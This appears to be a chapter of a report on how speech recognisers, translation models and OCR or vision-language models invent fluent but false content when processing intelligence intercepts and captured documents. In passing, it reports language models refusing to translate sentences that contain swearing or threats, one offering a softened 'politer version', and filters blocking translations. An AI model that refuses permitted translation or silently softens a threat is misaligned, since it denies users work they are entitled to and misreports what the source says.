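Checking locations against a map can expose errors, such as a tank position in the middle of a lake or a meeting at a bridge where there is no bridge. A 10-kilometre error may put a point somewhere clearly wrong, but a 100-metre error will usually look plausible and is enough to cause a strike on the wrong building.

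Names are harder to check. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared the names a language model found in meeting transcripts with those a person found. Of 92 full names only the model found, 22 matched someone in the voter records. Some may have been real speakers whom the person missed, but a made-up or misheard name can also belong to a real person, so finding a name in a database is weak evidence that anyone said it.

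A program can also compare the numbers in a translation with those in the source text. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found that a simple check like this caught only some of the defects in translated test questions and raised false alarms over Bengali numerals and Japanese fractions. Calendar and unit conversions would also trigger false alarms. If the speech recogniser gets a number wrong, the check will miss the error because the translation will match the incorrect transcript.

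Radio operators often repeat important numbers back to the sender, which gives the recogniser a second chance to transcribe them. If the two versions differ, a linguist should listen to the recording. A match is reassuring only if the recogniser processed the two separately, because a decoder that uses its own earlier text as context may copy the first number when the second is unclear.

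## How translation models turn garbled input into fluent sentences

In a cascade, translation software works from the speech recogniser's transcript, including any wrong words. It almost always returns a well-formed English sentence, even when a linguist reading the same transcript would see that the original sentence made no sense and say so.

Translation models turn garbled input into fluent sentences because of how they are trained. Developers train a model on a huge number of foreign sentences paired with their English translations. Most of the foreign sentences make sense, and nearly all the English ones do. Very few pairs match a garbled sentence with "unintelligible", so the model gives that answer a very low probability, however bad the input is. When the source is nonsense, the model relies mostly on which words usually follow each other in English, much as a speech recogniser does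 when the audio is full of static.

### A garbled order

In this constructed example, a Russian commander gives an order over a noisy radio, and static covers two of the words.

| Stage | Text | Visible damage |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | *kolonna stoit u mosta, ogon ne otkryvat do rassveta* ("the column is at the bridge, hold fire until dawn") | None |
| Recogniser | *kolonna stoit u mosta odin otkryvat do rassveta* | *odin otkryvat* is ungrammatical |
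| Translation | The column is at the bridge. One man will open it before dawn. | None |
| Summary | A man will open the bridge to the column before dawn. | None |

The recogniser wrote *odin* ("one") for *ogon ne* ("fire" and "not"). That is one substitution and one deletion in nine words, a word error rate of 22 percent, which is lower than the adapted recogniser's rate on Chicago police radio.

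A Russian speaker would pause at *odin otkryvat*, which means roughly "one to open". An English sentence needs a subject and a verb with a tense, so the translation model supplies "man" and "will". "Open" needs an object, and the nearest candidate is "bridge". The model also changes "until dawn" to "before dawn", because Russian *do* can mean either and "before" fits better once the "not" is gone. Each choice is reasonable, but together they turn an order to hold fire into a plan to open a bridge.

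Real software might translate the line differently. An old word-for-word program might have written "column stands at bridge one to open until dawn", and the analyst would have known to ask a linguist. Keeping the Russian transcript next to the English would also help, but only if someone who reads Russian looks at it.

### Detached, repeated and added text

Invented translations vary in how much of the sentence is false. In detached text, the whole sentence is fluent but unrelated to the source. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections. One of the paper's models translated it as a speech that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history".

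In repetitive text, the same few words keep recurring. Another of their German sentences was about production reaching 30 million pizzas in 1995, and the English translation was a rambling sentence about the US that kept repeating "has been in the".

Added text is harder to notice because the rest of the translation is right. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe an English sentence about the threat from "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The Dutch translation attributed the programme to North Korea, which the English sentence did not mention.

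An analyst can discard the pizza sentence immediately. The speech about blood would look out of place in a call about truck repairs, though perhaps not in a militant's sermon. The Dutch sentence names a country, and nothing in it would make a reader suspicious.

### Stray words and bad training pairs

The technical use of "hallucination" for such translations goes back at least to *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* by Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), which later papers usually cite under the name of another co-author, Katherine Lee. They showed that many common designs of translation network could produce text with no connection to the source. They found cases with a simple search that adds a word to a sentence and checks whether the translation changes beyond recognition. They reduced the problem by training on altered copies of the data. That training should help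 when a stray word enters an intact sentence, but it can't recover *ogon ne*, which is missing from the transcript.

Raunak and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable sentences were the ones a model had memorised. To find those, they trained ten small German-English models on different random parts of the same 160,000 sentence pairs. They counted a sentence as memorised if the models that had seen it in training translated it much better than the models that had not. They then put each of 30 common words in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random ones. At least one of the words produced a completely different translation for 51 of the memorised sentences, but for only one of the random sentences.

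The size of the gap depends on the measure of memorisation. Counting only exact matches with the reference translation gives figures of eight and four. Still, recognisers often insert stray words, so a cascade regularly gives its translation model the kind of input that caused these failures.

Bad training data can also cause a model to invent content when nobody has altered the input. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 false pairs to the training data, about 12 percent of the total, in several patterns. In one pattern, each of 21 English sentences appeared a thousand times, each time paired with a different, unrelated German sentence. The resulting model invented translations for nine of 21 German sentences it had never seen, and for eight of the 21 it exactly copied an English sentence from the training data. It translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future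 as a claim that a football player had never experienced such a victory.

In the reverse pattern, each of 21 German sentences appeared a thousand times, each time with a different English sentence. This model produced repetitive text for 16 of the 21. Both effects were weaker from English into German, with two copied sentences and ten repetitive ones.

The false pairs barely affected BLEU, the usual test score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The clean German-English model scored 33.65, and the others scored between 33.26 and 34.03. A service choosing a model by BLEU might have picked one of the damaged ones.

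The fault can also grow when developers use one model's translations to train another. Raunak and colleagues had their models retranslate the German side of the original training data and used an automatic rule to count likely inventions. The rule flagged 41 of the original human translations, 120 from the clean model and 688 from the model that had learned to copy stock English sentences.

### Continuing from a wrong start

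A translation model usually learns to predict each word of a reference translation given the correct words before it. In use, the model has to continue from its own words, which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Wang and Sennrich (2020) argued in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* that exposure bias makes models rely too heavily on what they have already written.

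Researchers trained German-English models on medical text and had people judge the translations. For medical sentences, 1 to 2 percent of the translations were inventions, English that was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the German. For IT texts, legal texts, the Koran and film subtitles, the rate was 33 to 35 percent. An instruction in the Koran not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines."

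Wang and Sennrich also measured the probability that a model gave to correct translations of the unfamiliar texts and to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translations were clearly more probable only in the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so a model that started wrong would probably not return to the meaning of the source.

The way a program searches for a translation can make this worse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first word of the correct translation has a probability of 0.2 and each later word has 0.3. The first word of a stock sentence from a medicine leaflet has a probability of 0.02, but each later word has 0.5 because the model has seen the sentence so often. After one word, the stock sentence is ten times less probable than the correct translation. It then gains a factor of about 1.7 with each word, so it is ahead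 five words later.

Many translation programs use beam search, which keeps several partial translations and at the end chooses the one with the highest total probability. This lets a program produce the stock sentence, which it would never have started if it always took the most probable next word. When Wang and Sennrich raised the number of partial translations from one to 50, the rate of invention on unfamiliar text rose from 27 to 39 percent.

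Their remedy was to train the models further on the models' own complete translations, scoring each against the reference. This cut the rates from 33 and 35 percent to 26 and 29 percent. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a simpler approach, which replaces a tenth of the words with random ones during training so that the model gets used to imperfect text. The modest effect of the first remedy suggests that exposure bias is only part of the problem. The models had also learned very little outside medicine.

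### Large multilingual models

The models in these experiments were small, and larger ones are more robust in some respects. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and M2M-100, a family of open models that translate between 100 languages. The researchers misspelled words, changed capital letters and put common words in front of English sentences. No model's average rate of invention rose above 0.3 percent for any group of languages, and languages with plenty of training data had almost none. But the researchers used only sentences that the models had translated well before the change, and a noisy transcript would rarely contain such sentences.

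Unfamiliar subjects also mattered less. M2M-100's translations did not consistently contain more invented content for medical text than for Wikipedia text. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the model's 7.5 billion training sentences, collected from the web, cover many subjects. The web contains much less military radio slang than medical text, so an intercept may be as unfamiliar to a large model as the Koran was to the model trained on medical text.

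On unaltered sentences, the largest M2M-100 model invented text in an average of zero percent of translations for well-resourced languages, rising to 11.2 percent for those with little training data. The mid-sized model invented text in 2.3 percent of translations into English and 4.1 percent of those out of it, which favours a service whose analysts read English. For languages with moderate or plentiful data, nearly all the inventions into English were also repetitive, so a reader would spot them. Text detached from the source was more common in low-resource languages, where the models drew less on the original sentence.

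A smaller model called SMaLL100, trained partly to imitate the largest one, had a rate of 2.4 percent on the low-resource languages. Its decoder has three layers instead of twelve, and Guerreiro and colleagues think this forces it to rely more on the source. Its training on equal amounts of data for each language pair may also explain the result. A smaller decoder does not always help, since the version of Whisper with fewer decoder layers looped more. SMaLL100's translations were also not necessarily better overall.

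Guerreiro and colleagues also found the effect that Raunak's team had produced on purpose occurring outside the laboratory. More than one in eight of the inventions in Tamil contained toxic language, and several models produced the same toxic sentences for unrelated sources. Exact copies of these sentences appeared in the web data used to build the training set. An intelligence service could mistake such a sentence for a threat, particularly if it appeared in the translations of several calls.

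A second translation helps only if it comes from a sufficiently different model. When one M2M-100 model produced text unrelated to the source, others in the family often failed on the same sentence, probably because they were trained on the same data. Models outside the family were more useful, and NLLB generally improved the translations more than ChatGPT did for low- and medium-resource languages.

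ChatGPT failed in different ways, sometimes answering in the wrong language, writing more than the source contained or replying that the sentence could not be translated. Most of these failures disappeared when Guerreiro and colleagues ran the request again.

### Additions by large language models

Large language models now do much of the translating. In work from April 2026, Vasileva and Sim, of the translation software company Language Weaver, examined the text that these models add. The company's automatic quality scoring sometimes rated a translation "good" when humans had labeled it only "adequate", partly because the scoring model failed to detect extra text.

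Some of the extra text is easy to recognise, such as "Translation into Italian:" before an otherwise good translation. Some models refused to translate a sentence because it contained swearing or a threat, both of which are common in intercepts, and one offered to translate a politer version. A refusal at least shows the analyst that something is missing, but a politer version could turn a threat into a complaint.

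In "partially detached" output, a chunk of the text has no basis in the source. "Minimally detached" output adds only a word or two, like the reference to North Korea. Vasileva and Sim looked for these small additions in 197 English-to-Italian translations that translators had commented on, and found added content in 22. Because the translators had singled out those sentences, this isn't a rate for ordinary output. The additions were mostly harmless, such as calling a view of the sea "breathtaking" or a large colour screen bright. But a similar adjective added to the translation of an intercept could change how an analyst judged the speaker's mood or the quality of a weapon.

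Good human translators also add words to spell out what the source leaves implicit, so that new readers can understand it. They call this explicitation. Vasileva and Sim give examples from 2025 models. "NSW" became "New South Wales" in Italian, an "A&E" department became an emergency room, and "Biden's DOJ" became Biden's Department of Justice. These translations add words but no new facts, whereas the reference to North Korea adds a fact, even if it is true.

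They had translators confirm the examples because no program could reliably tell the two apart. Their own check flagged two or more consecutive words in the translation that matched nothing in the source. It found 17 of the 22 additions and raised 59 false alarms. Only three false alarms were clearly explicitation, and many came from ordinary differences between the languages, such as Italian needing several words for "get".

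Even legitimate additions can be risky in intercepts. One model expanded "Al's was around the corner" to "Al's *shop*", which Vasileva and Sim count as a correct addition. In a newspaper article, the context would usually make clear what "Al's" meant. In a tapped call, it could be a flat, and the analyst would not know that the software had added "shop". A linguist can put such a word in brackets to show that she supplied it.

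Small language models may also fail because they never start translating. *Finding the Translation Switch* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's Gemma-2-2B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and found a few internal features that were active when the model began a translation. Switching off such features in one layer raised the rate of unfaithful output by 48 percentage points. Doubling the strength of a single feature cut that rate from 19.2 to 10.4 percent for English to Chinese, and from 42.5 to 29.5 percent for English to Arabic. These rates include empty output, output in the wrong language and refusals, and another language model judged the output, so they are weak evidence of how often the model adds a false detail. They do show that a service can't assume a small offline model will behave like the large ones in the news.

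### Skipping or repairing the transcript

The cascade in the constructed example failed because the recogniser had to choose *odin* before the meaning of the sentence was taken into account. Direct speech translation avoids this step by using a single model to turn the audio into English. That model can consider the faint remains of *ogon ne* together with the rest of the order. Tone of voice could also help it distinguish an order from a question.

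The disadvantage of direct translation is that it produces no Russian transcript. A linguist could not glance at *odin otkryvat* and know where to listen, as she could with the cascade, so she would have to play the whole call. Static that makes Whisper invent words when transcribing could also make it invent them when translating, because the same decoder does both. A service with enough computing power could run both a direct model and a cascade on the same call and send a linguist the passages where the English differs in meaning. This comparison could still miss errors, because both systems guess from context and may produce the same wrong translation.

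A cheaper option is to keep the cascade but have a language model correct the transcript before translation. Its knowledge of Russian would probably let it detect that *odin otkryvat* is wrong. The most likely correction is *ogon otkryvat do rassveta*, which is grammatical and restores a common military phrase. This lowers the word error rate from 22 to 11 percent, because only the word *ne* ("not") is still missing. Without it, the transcript reads as an order to open fire before dawn.

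The example is made up, but related experiments have found both gains and harms. Wang, Huang and colleagues used a language model to repair speaker labels, and it did well only after special training. Chaparala's team used one to filter police-radio transcripts, and the transcripts it let through got worse over time. Both models worked only from text, which can show whether a sentence is plausible but not whether anyone said it.

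The service could limit how far the correcting model strays by giving it the recogniser's alternatives for each doubtful word, instead of just the top choice. It should also keep the original transcript and mark every changed word. Otherwise, a linguist who checks the translation against the corrected Russian will find that they agree, and could miss errors the correcting model introduced.

Translation companies also use language models to revise finished translations. *AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) evaluated such a system on 71,262 segments translated from English into ten languages, and 60 professional translators judged 6,618 of them. Commercial source text is normally intact, so a reviser can find a mistranslation by comparing the translation with the source. With an intercept, the reviser has only the damaged transcript, in which one man does seem to be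 opening something, so the comparison would not reveal the error.

### Have better models solved the problem?

Recent models translate well enough that some organisations are tempted to drop the human check. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI, measured how much its translators had to correct in late 2025. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish news article, reports the results for 119 articles in ten language pairs, which took 1,068 hours. The translators changed 27 percent of the AI's text before publication. Three in four corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced, and 5 to 6 percent of those errors changed the meaning, which is about four in every 100 corrections.

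Four in a hundred is low enough that most people would accept it for a product list, but these translators had clean written sources and could read both languages. A garbled transcript would probably produce more changes of meaning, and an analyst who can't read the source has no way to find them. The figures also cover every kind of error, so they don't show how many were inventions.

Even with human review, some false content got through. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that Wikipedia editors noticed errors in the association's translations. In *Ten thousand translated articles*, 7804j gives the association's side but concedes that some articles had made-up citations and some translators had plainly not read their own output. In the most serious case, a translator added content not in the source and cited an unrelated page for it. 7804j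 blames the translator's editorial decision more than the software, but adds that the AI draft made the addition easier to miss.

According to 7804j, editors flagged well under 1 percent of the association's 10,000 articles for problems of this kind. The low rate is reassuring about the project as a whole, but it includes only problems that somebody noticed, on a public website where anyone can compare an article with its original. An intelligence report has far fewer readers, and most of them will never see the source.

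Professional translators say that fluency has made the remaining errors harder to find. A medical translator quoted by Realtid saw an AI translation turn the Greek letter for "micro" into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. A legal translator found that "Madame X, épouse Y", which means that Mrs X is the wife of Y, had become a statement that X was marrying Y. Both translations read normally, and the second would lead an analyst to expect a wedding.

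## Languages and dialects with little training data

Guerreiro and colleagues found that translation models invented far more text in low-resource languages than in well-resourced ones. A low-resource language is one with little recorded, transcribed or translated material to train on. Many languages that intelligence services need are low-resource, as are most spoken dialects of larger languages.

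### Why thin data leads to invention

A lack of data has much the same effect as static. If the Tigrinya word for "depot" appeared only twice in a model's training data, the sound of that word has little influence on the transcript, even on a perfectly clear line. The model relies instead on expectations it learned mostly from other languages.

In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta. They used a million sentences of ordinary text in Swahili, but had only 451,789 in Igbo and 108,187 in Bambara, a language of Mali. The model's chrF++ scores for translation into English fell in the same order, from 63.5 for Swahili to 52.6 for Igbo and 38.6 for Bambara. chrF++ scores range from 0 to 100 and are based on the short sequences of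 characters and words that a translation shares with a reference translation.

The way models split text makes the shortage worse. They read it in pieces from a fixed list, which developers usually build from the most frequent letter sequences in the training data. A common English word is a single piece. The Tigrinya greeting *selam* has three characters in its own script, but a model with no pieces for that script may have to read it as nine bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. Each byte occurs in many unrelated words, so the model needs many examples to learn what the nine mean together.

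Even when a translation model has little training data in the source language, it has plenty in English, so it can build a whole English sentence around one word it recognizes. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad. The original sentence was about Panama making face masks compulsory outdoors, but Google's Gemini produced a translation about the Panama Papers and how the wealthy hide their assets.

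Much of the available material in small languages is religious. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes one speech collection that covers nearly 700 languages using Bible recordings, and another, also mainly religious, that covers more than 4,000. A model trained on such material may translate words for prayer better than words for illness. When Bansal's team gave GPT-4o a phrase in Nigerian Fulfulde that meant "since you have a fever", it wrote "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." The team did not trace this error to the training data. But a model trained on medical text, described by Wang and Sennrich, made the opposite mistake when it translated a line of the Koran as a warning about using machines.

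Some of the data also has the wrong language label. Keren and colleagues commissioned new recordings for their recogniser and had proficient speakers check small samples in 206 languages. The checks found wrong labels in 20 of the languages, and the researchers single out Arabic and Fula (the group that includes Fulfulde) as especially difficult. Labelling errors arise partly because a language can have several names and speakers may disagree about what counts as a dialect. A model trained on mislabelled recordings learns to transcribe speech in one language as text in another.

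### Dinka and Kanuri

In May and June 2026, Bansal and colleagues ran seven translation systems on 2,100 test sentences about the Covid pandemic, in 36 languages. The systems were Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Several are small, cheap models, and the team switched off reasoning in the GPT-5.4 models, so the strongest current models may do better.

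The test includes 104 sentences of medical conversation, the part most like a telephone call. For Kanuri and Dinka, a language of South Sudan, the language models often invented the translation of this entire part. The team calls its check preliminary and gives no count. Models may translate conversational sentences badly because they are short and give little context, and because religious books contain few like them.

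Some invented content would alarm an analyst. A Dinka sentence about adding antiseptic to soap mentioned its "killing action" on germs. Gemini translated this as a statement that if nobody in a place called Akoor was sick, "they should be killed immediately". GPT-5.4-mini turned advice on screening patients with fever into a complaint that people are lazy, foolish and full of hatred. Other translations reversed the facts. A Kanuri sentence was about Turkey seizing ventilators on their way to Spain, but Gemini's translation described Turkey sending them there.

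Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to translate 62 percent of the Dinka sentences and 35 percent of the Kanuri ones, and said in some replies that it had no reliable knowledge of Dinka. Gemini never refused. For an analyst, a refusal is far more useful than an invented threat. Bansal's team counts refusals as failures, which makes sense for an aid worker who needs a translation immediately. An intelligence service that ranked models by how often they produced a translation would favour models that invent content.

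OpenAI's content filters also blocked 17 percent of GPT-5.4's English translations from Sorani Kurdish and 28 percent from Dinka. The researchers could not tell whether the models had invented hateful text or the filters had misjudged harmless text. An analyst whose translation is blocked can't tell whether the speaker made a threat.

### Current scores and what they conceal

Results for languages of military interest are much better than those for Dinka. The table gives chrF++ scores from Bansal and colleagues, leaving out systems that did not support a given language.

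| Language | Into English, best system | Into English, worst system | From English, best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (written standard) | 69.19 | 66.51 | 59.32 |
| Pashto | 65.92 | 58.82 | 48.52 |
| Dari | 65.88 | 62.05 | 48.15 |
| Somali | 59.39 | 49.26 | 46.62 |
| Tigrinya (Ethiopian) | 56.83 | 36.56 | 25.41 |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | 52.64 | 37.82 | 24.89 |
| Kanuri | 46.33 | 21.82 | 29.94 |
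| Dinka | 33.63 | 17.48 | 25.31 |

The best systems for translating Pashto and Dari into English score within about three points of the best for Arabic. The choice of system matters more for Tigrinya, where the best and worst are 20 points apart in the Ethiopian variety, compared with less than three in Arabic. Scores for translation from English are lower, though they aren't strictly comparable because the measure treats each target language differently.

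The researchers call a translation system usable if it scores at least 45 on chrF++ and 30 on BLEU. To check these thresholds, four people compared samples of the English output with the reference and rated them from 1 to 5, with 3 as the lowest usable rating. Gemini averaged 3.73 on Eritrean Tigrinya, but 6.6 percent of its sentences got the lowest rating, given to text that is incomprehensible or seriously misleading. Microsoft had 11.3 percent. An analyst who knew only the average would not expect so many bad sentences. These percentages aren't invention rates, because the lowest rating also covers other errors.

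One sentence can be completely wrong even when most others are fine. Gemini's Lingala translations averaged 3.58, yet it turned a statement that Pakistan would not evacuate its citizens from China into an announcement that Pakistan would launch a person into space with China.

The scores also go out of date. Google's score for translating Somali into English was 57.53 in 2023, 37.13 in 2025 and 59.39 in 2026, on the same sentences. A service that tested the software in 2023 and relied on the result for two years would have missed a drop of about 20 points. The test sentences are also edited text, much of it from Wikipedia, and the models may have seen them in training. Translations of slang from a bad telephone line would almost certainly score lower.

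### Dialects of a larger language

Arabic has plenty of training data, but mainly in its standard form, the language of news, books and official speech. Nobody grows up speaking this form at home. On the phone, Moroccans, Iraqis and Egyptians each use a dialect that differs from the standard in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. "Now" is *al-an* in the standard, *daba* in Morocco, *hassa* in Iraq and *dilwa'ti* in Egypt. People have traditionally written these dialects far less than they speak them, so there are fewer transcripts to train on.

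A model trained on little Dinka has no close substitute for it, and its output may be strange enough to make an analyst suspicious. With an Arabic dialect, the model can draw on Standard Arabic, which is closely related and has far more training data. It may replace an unfamiliar dialect word with a standard one that sounds similar, and the result will look like good Arabic. A linguist trained only in Standard Arabic might approve it.

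Confusing two dialects can be just as bad. In Egypt, *mashi* means "okay", but in Morocco much the same word means "not". If a recogniser or translator treats a Moroccan call as Egyptian, a denial can become an agreement. The 69.19 for Arabic in the table is little help in judging this risk, because it measures the written standard.

*LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) tested how well language models translate between standard Bangla and Sylheti. Sylheti, which the paper classifies as a dialect of Bangla, has about 11 million speakers, while Bangla has more than 200 million. When translating into Sylheti, the models often left Bangla words in place or used words from other dialects. All of them did better translating into Bangla, the direction an analyst would need, but a model can still write fluent Bangla that doesn't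 mean what the Sylheti speaker said.

Annotators read five models' translations of 200 sentences in each direction. With ordinary prompts, typically 15 to 17 percent of the outputs contained invented text or text inconsistent with the source, a definition that also covers some plain mistranslations. The sentences were written text from websites and social media, so the rate for transcribed speech is probably higher.

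### What prompting and training gain

Prama and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with a longer prompt that included Sylheti grammar rules, a dictionary of words and idioms, and an instruction to prefer natural speech to literal translation. The rate of invention fell to between 12.6 and 13.8 percent. A fall from 16 to 13 percent is only six of the 200 sentences, which could be chance for one model, but the rate fell for all five. Scores on chrF, a metric closely related to chrF++, rose by two to five points for translation from Sylheti into Bangla.

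A service may see smaller gains than these, because part of the dictionary came from the same collection as the test sentences and so probably suited them unusually well. The paper is also inconsistent, giving the dictionary's size as both 2,260 and 3,106 word pairs and naming different models in different places. Still, a dictionary and a page of grammar are inexpensive, and they exist for many languages that have almost no translated text. Even with this help, about one translation in eight contained errors in content.

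Training can change a model more than a prompt can, if there is suitable data. A service with a large store of intercepts can train on those, as Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly did for spoken Arabic. A service without such a store can train a small model on a large model's translations. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues did this by having the large model translate each sentence ten times and training small models on all ten versions. For most language pairs, this produced fewer inventions than training on a single version. The small models are about 5 percent of the size of the large one, so they suit a laptop in the field.

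The exception was English to Bambara, where the large model was weakest. The small model invented more than before when it was trained on the ten most probable versions that beam search could find. The large model could produce few good translations, so the later versions were probably poor. Choosing the words partly at random worked better. The study reports invention only as curves of similarity to the reference, not as rates, but it suggests that this kind of training is riskiest for the languages with the least data.

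### Mixed languages and informal spelling

Many people switch languages within a call, or even within a sentence. An Afghan might begin in Pashto and quote someone in Dari, and a Moroccan might use a French word for a meeting or a vehicle in an Arabic sentence. Language identification software usually gives a whole stretch of audio one label. If that label is "Pashto", the recogniser may transcribe the Dari words as similar-sounding Pashto words.

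Labelling shorter stretches helps only up to a point, because a single borrowed word is too short to identify reliably. A sudden drop in the recogniser's probabilities in the middle of a clear recording may be a better clue, and a linguist could listen to those passages first. Common foreign words may cause less trouble if the training speakers also used them. Keren and colleagues told their speakers to pronounce foreign terms as they would with other native speakers.

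Many Arabic speakers write text messages in dialect using Latin letters, with digits for sounds that English lacks, such as 3 for the consonant *ayn* and 7 for a strong *h*. The Egyptian word for "car" becomes *3arabiya*. When translating messages from a captured phone, a program that splits off the digit could report three of something, and a search for numbers would return thousands of ordinary words.

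Dialects often have no agreed spelling, even in their own script. An Egyptian can write "I want" as *ayez* or *awez*, and both are correct. An analyst who searches for one will miss the other. Variant spellings also inflate the word error rate, which counts a correct word in a different spelling as a substitution, so a dialect recogniser may be better than its score suggests. Keren's team found that spelling inconsistencies were among the most common faults in its transcripts.

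### Searching instead of translating

American research agencies once designed programmes around these limits. IARPA's Babel programme aimed to add each new language quickly, using a limited amount of transcribed telephone speech, and tested systems mainly on keyword search. MATERIAL, which IARPA started in 2017, added translation. An analyst would type a query in English, and the system would find relevant documents and recordings in a low-resource language. It would then summarise them in English so that the analyst could decide which ones to send to a linguist.

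DARPA's LORELEI programme began in 2015 and was designed for emergencies, such as earthquakes and epidemics, in which no software is ready for the local language. It aimed to identify names, places, events and needs within days or even hours, so that responders could see what was happening. Researchers also worked on machine translation, but the programme did not depend on full, accurate translations.

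A recogniser that is useless for transcription can still work for finding a particular word. Suppose it gets only half the words in a transcript right, and a man says "depot" five times in a call. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 97 percent chance of catching the word at least once. The real chance is lower, because a recogniser that misses a word once will often miss it again. A search program can also check the recogniser's second and third choices for each word, which a finished transcript leaves out.

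This approach assumes that a linguist will listen to what the search finds. Modern models make that step easier to skip because they produce a complete English text even for Dinka. A fluent text can make an analyst think that a linguist is no longer needed for the language, when the software may only be good enough to sort the calls.

### What Omnilingual ASR changed

Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. Its training data includes 17 of the Babel language packs. Meta also paid speakers of 348 languages to answer questions aloud about everyday subjects, so the model was trained on some ordinary speech as well as the religious recordings. These answers total 3,350 hours, an average of just under ten hours per language.

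The recordings needed a lot of checking. The most common serious fault in the transcripts was text that did not match the audio, followed by incomplete or summarised text. Training on such transcripts can cause a recogniser to output words that nobody said. Keren and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty material they found and used an earlier model to filter out further mismatches.

They also treated street noise, strong wind and background voices as serious faults. That makes sense for teaching a model a new language, but for some languages it may mean the model is trained on little bad audio. The model would then have had little training on either the speech in an intercept or the channel that carried it.

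One version of the model can attempt a language not in its training data. The user supplies a few recordings with correct transcripts, and the model uses them as examples when it transcribes a new recording. A service could have a linguist transcribe a handful of calls instead of hundreds of hours of audio. The developers say that this version can't yet match a fully trained one, and the linguist would still have to check how far it falls short.

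Another option lets the user tell the model which language and script to expect. The team added it because the model could confuse closely related languages and because some languages, such as Urdu, have more than one script. It should help when a linguist has already identified the language by ear. The developers trained the model to work with or without a language label, and it may do better without one if the label comes from an unreliable identification program.

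Meta released the recogniser in two designs, a CTC model and one that adds a decoder like those in large language models. Meta presents the second as more accurate, but a CTC model inserted far fewer words than Whisper on Chicago police radio. The difference matters most in a language that nobody in the service can read. In that case, the service could run both designs and send a linguist the stretches where only the decoder model produced a full sentence.

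## Reading captured documents with OCR and vision-language models

Machine transcription can add invented text to a captured letter or ledger before it is translated. Conventional OCR and vision-language models make different errors on the same damaged page.

### One damaged line

In a constructed example, a handwritten ledger contains the Arabic line *istalama Abu Hamid ishrin battaniyya*, "Abu Hamid received twenty blankets". A stain covers the middle of the last word, leaving only the initial *b* and the ending *-iyya* legible. The Arabic word for "rifle", *bunduqiyya*, has the same first letter, ending and number of letters.

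Conventional OCR first finds the lines on the page. In many current programs, a neural network then labels narrow slices of each line with a letter or a blank, much as a CTC recogniser labels slices of sound. The network reads the first four words of this line correctly, but it labels whatever dark shapes it finds under the stain and produces something like *b#;~iyya*.

A vision-language model also uses the words it has already written to predict the next one. Suppose the visible letters of an Arabic word fit both "blanket" and "rifle". If the lines above list ammunition, "rifle" is more likely, so the model writes *bunduqiyya*, the Arabic word for rifle.

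| | Last word | Character error rate for the line | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the page | *battaniyya* | | Abu Hamid received twenty blankets |
| Conventional OCR | *b#;~iyya* | 11% | Abu Hamid received twenty (nonsense) |
| Vision-language model | *bunduqiyya* | 11% | Abu Hamid received twenty rifles |

Both programs get three of the line's 27 characters wrong, counting spaces in the Arabic script. A translation model may turn the nonsense into a fluent translation, as it does with garbled transcripts, so someone has to look at the Arabic text to notice the errors.

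Both dedicated OCR models and vision-language models can replace a word with another real word. Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, trained one model of each kind on eighteenth-century print and tested them on about 10,000 lines of English. The vision-language model, Qwen, had a character error rate of 0.60 percent, against 1.05 percent for TrOCR, a dedicated OCR model that also has a text decoder. Qwen turned "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced", which reverses the sense. TrOCR turned "Lords" into "hards", which a reader would notice, but many of its errors were also real words, such as "incapable" for "inequality". A spelling checker would miss such errors from either model.

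### Which pages cause which errors

Captured papers are usually harder to read than printed books. In the preprint *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?*, Farazi, Alam and colleagues (2026) explain that Arabic letters join together and change shape with their position, and that small dots distinguish many of them. In the middle of a word, *b*, *t*, *n* and *y* share the same stroke and differ only in their dots. If fading or a burn removes the dots, several words are possible, and a vision-language model will tend to pick the most common one.

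Models also write words where no text survives. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 18 set-ups on 175 pages from the archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The pages are mostly typewritten reports by government agencies, scanned from microfilm in pure black and white, and are similar to what an intelligence service might capture. Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers used only software that runs locally. In one region with no recoverable text, most of the vision-language models wrote plausible words, which differed from model to model.

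Vision-language models tend to invent entries when they read lists or fill in forms. Gardella's team found that the models added names to lists even when the print was clear. An added name on a list of a militant group's members could make someone a suspect who was never on the list. When Farazi and colleagues asked a model to fill in catalogue fields for a manuscript, it put ordinary text from the page into fields that should have been empty.

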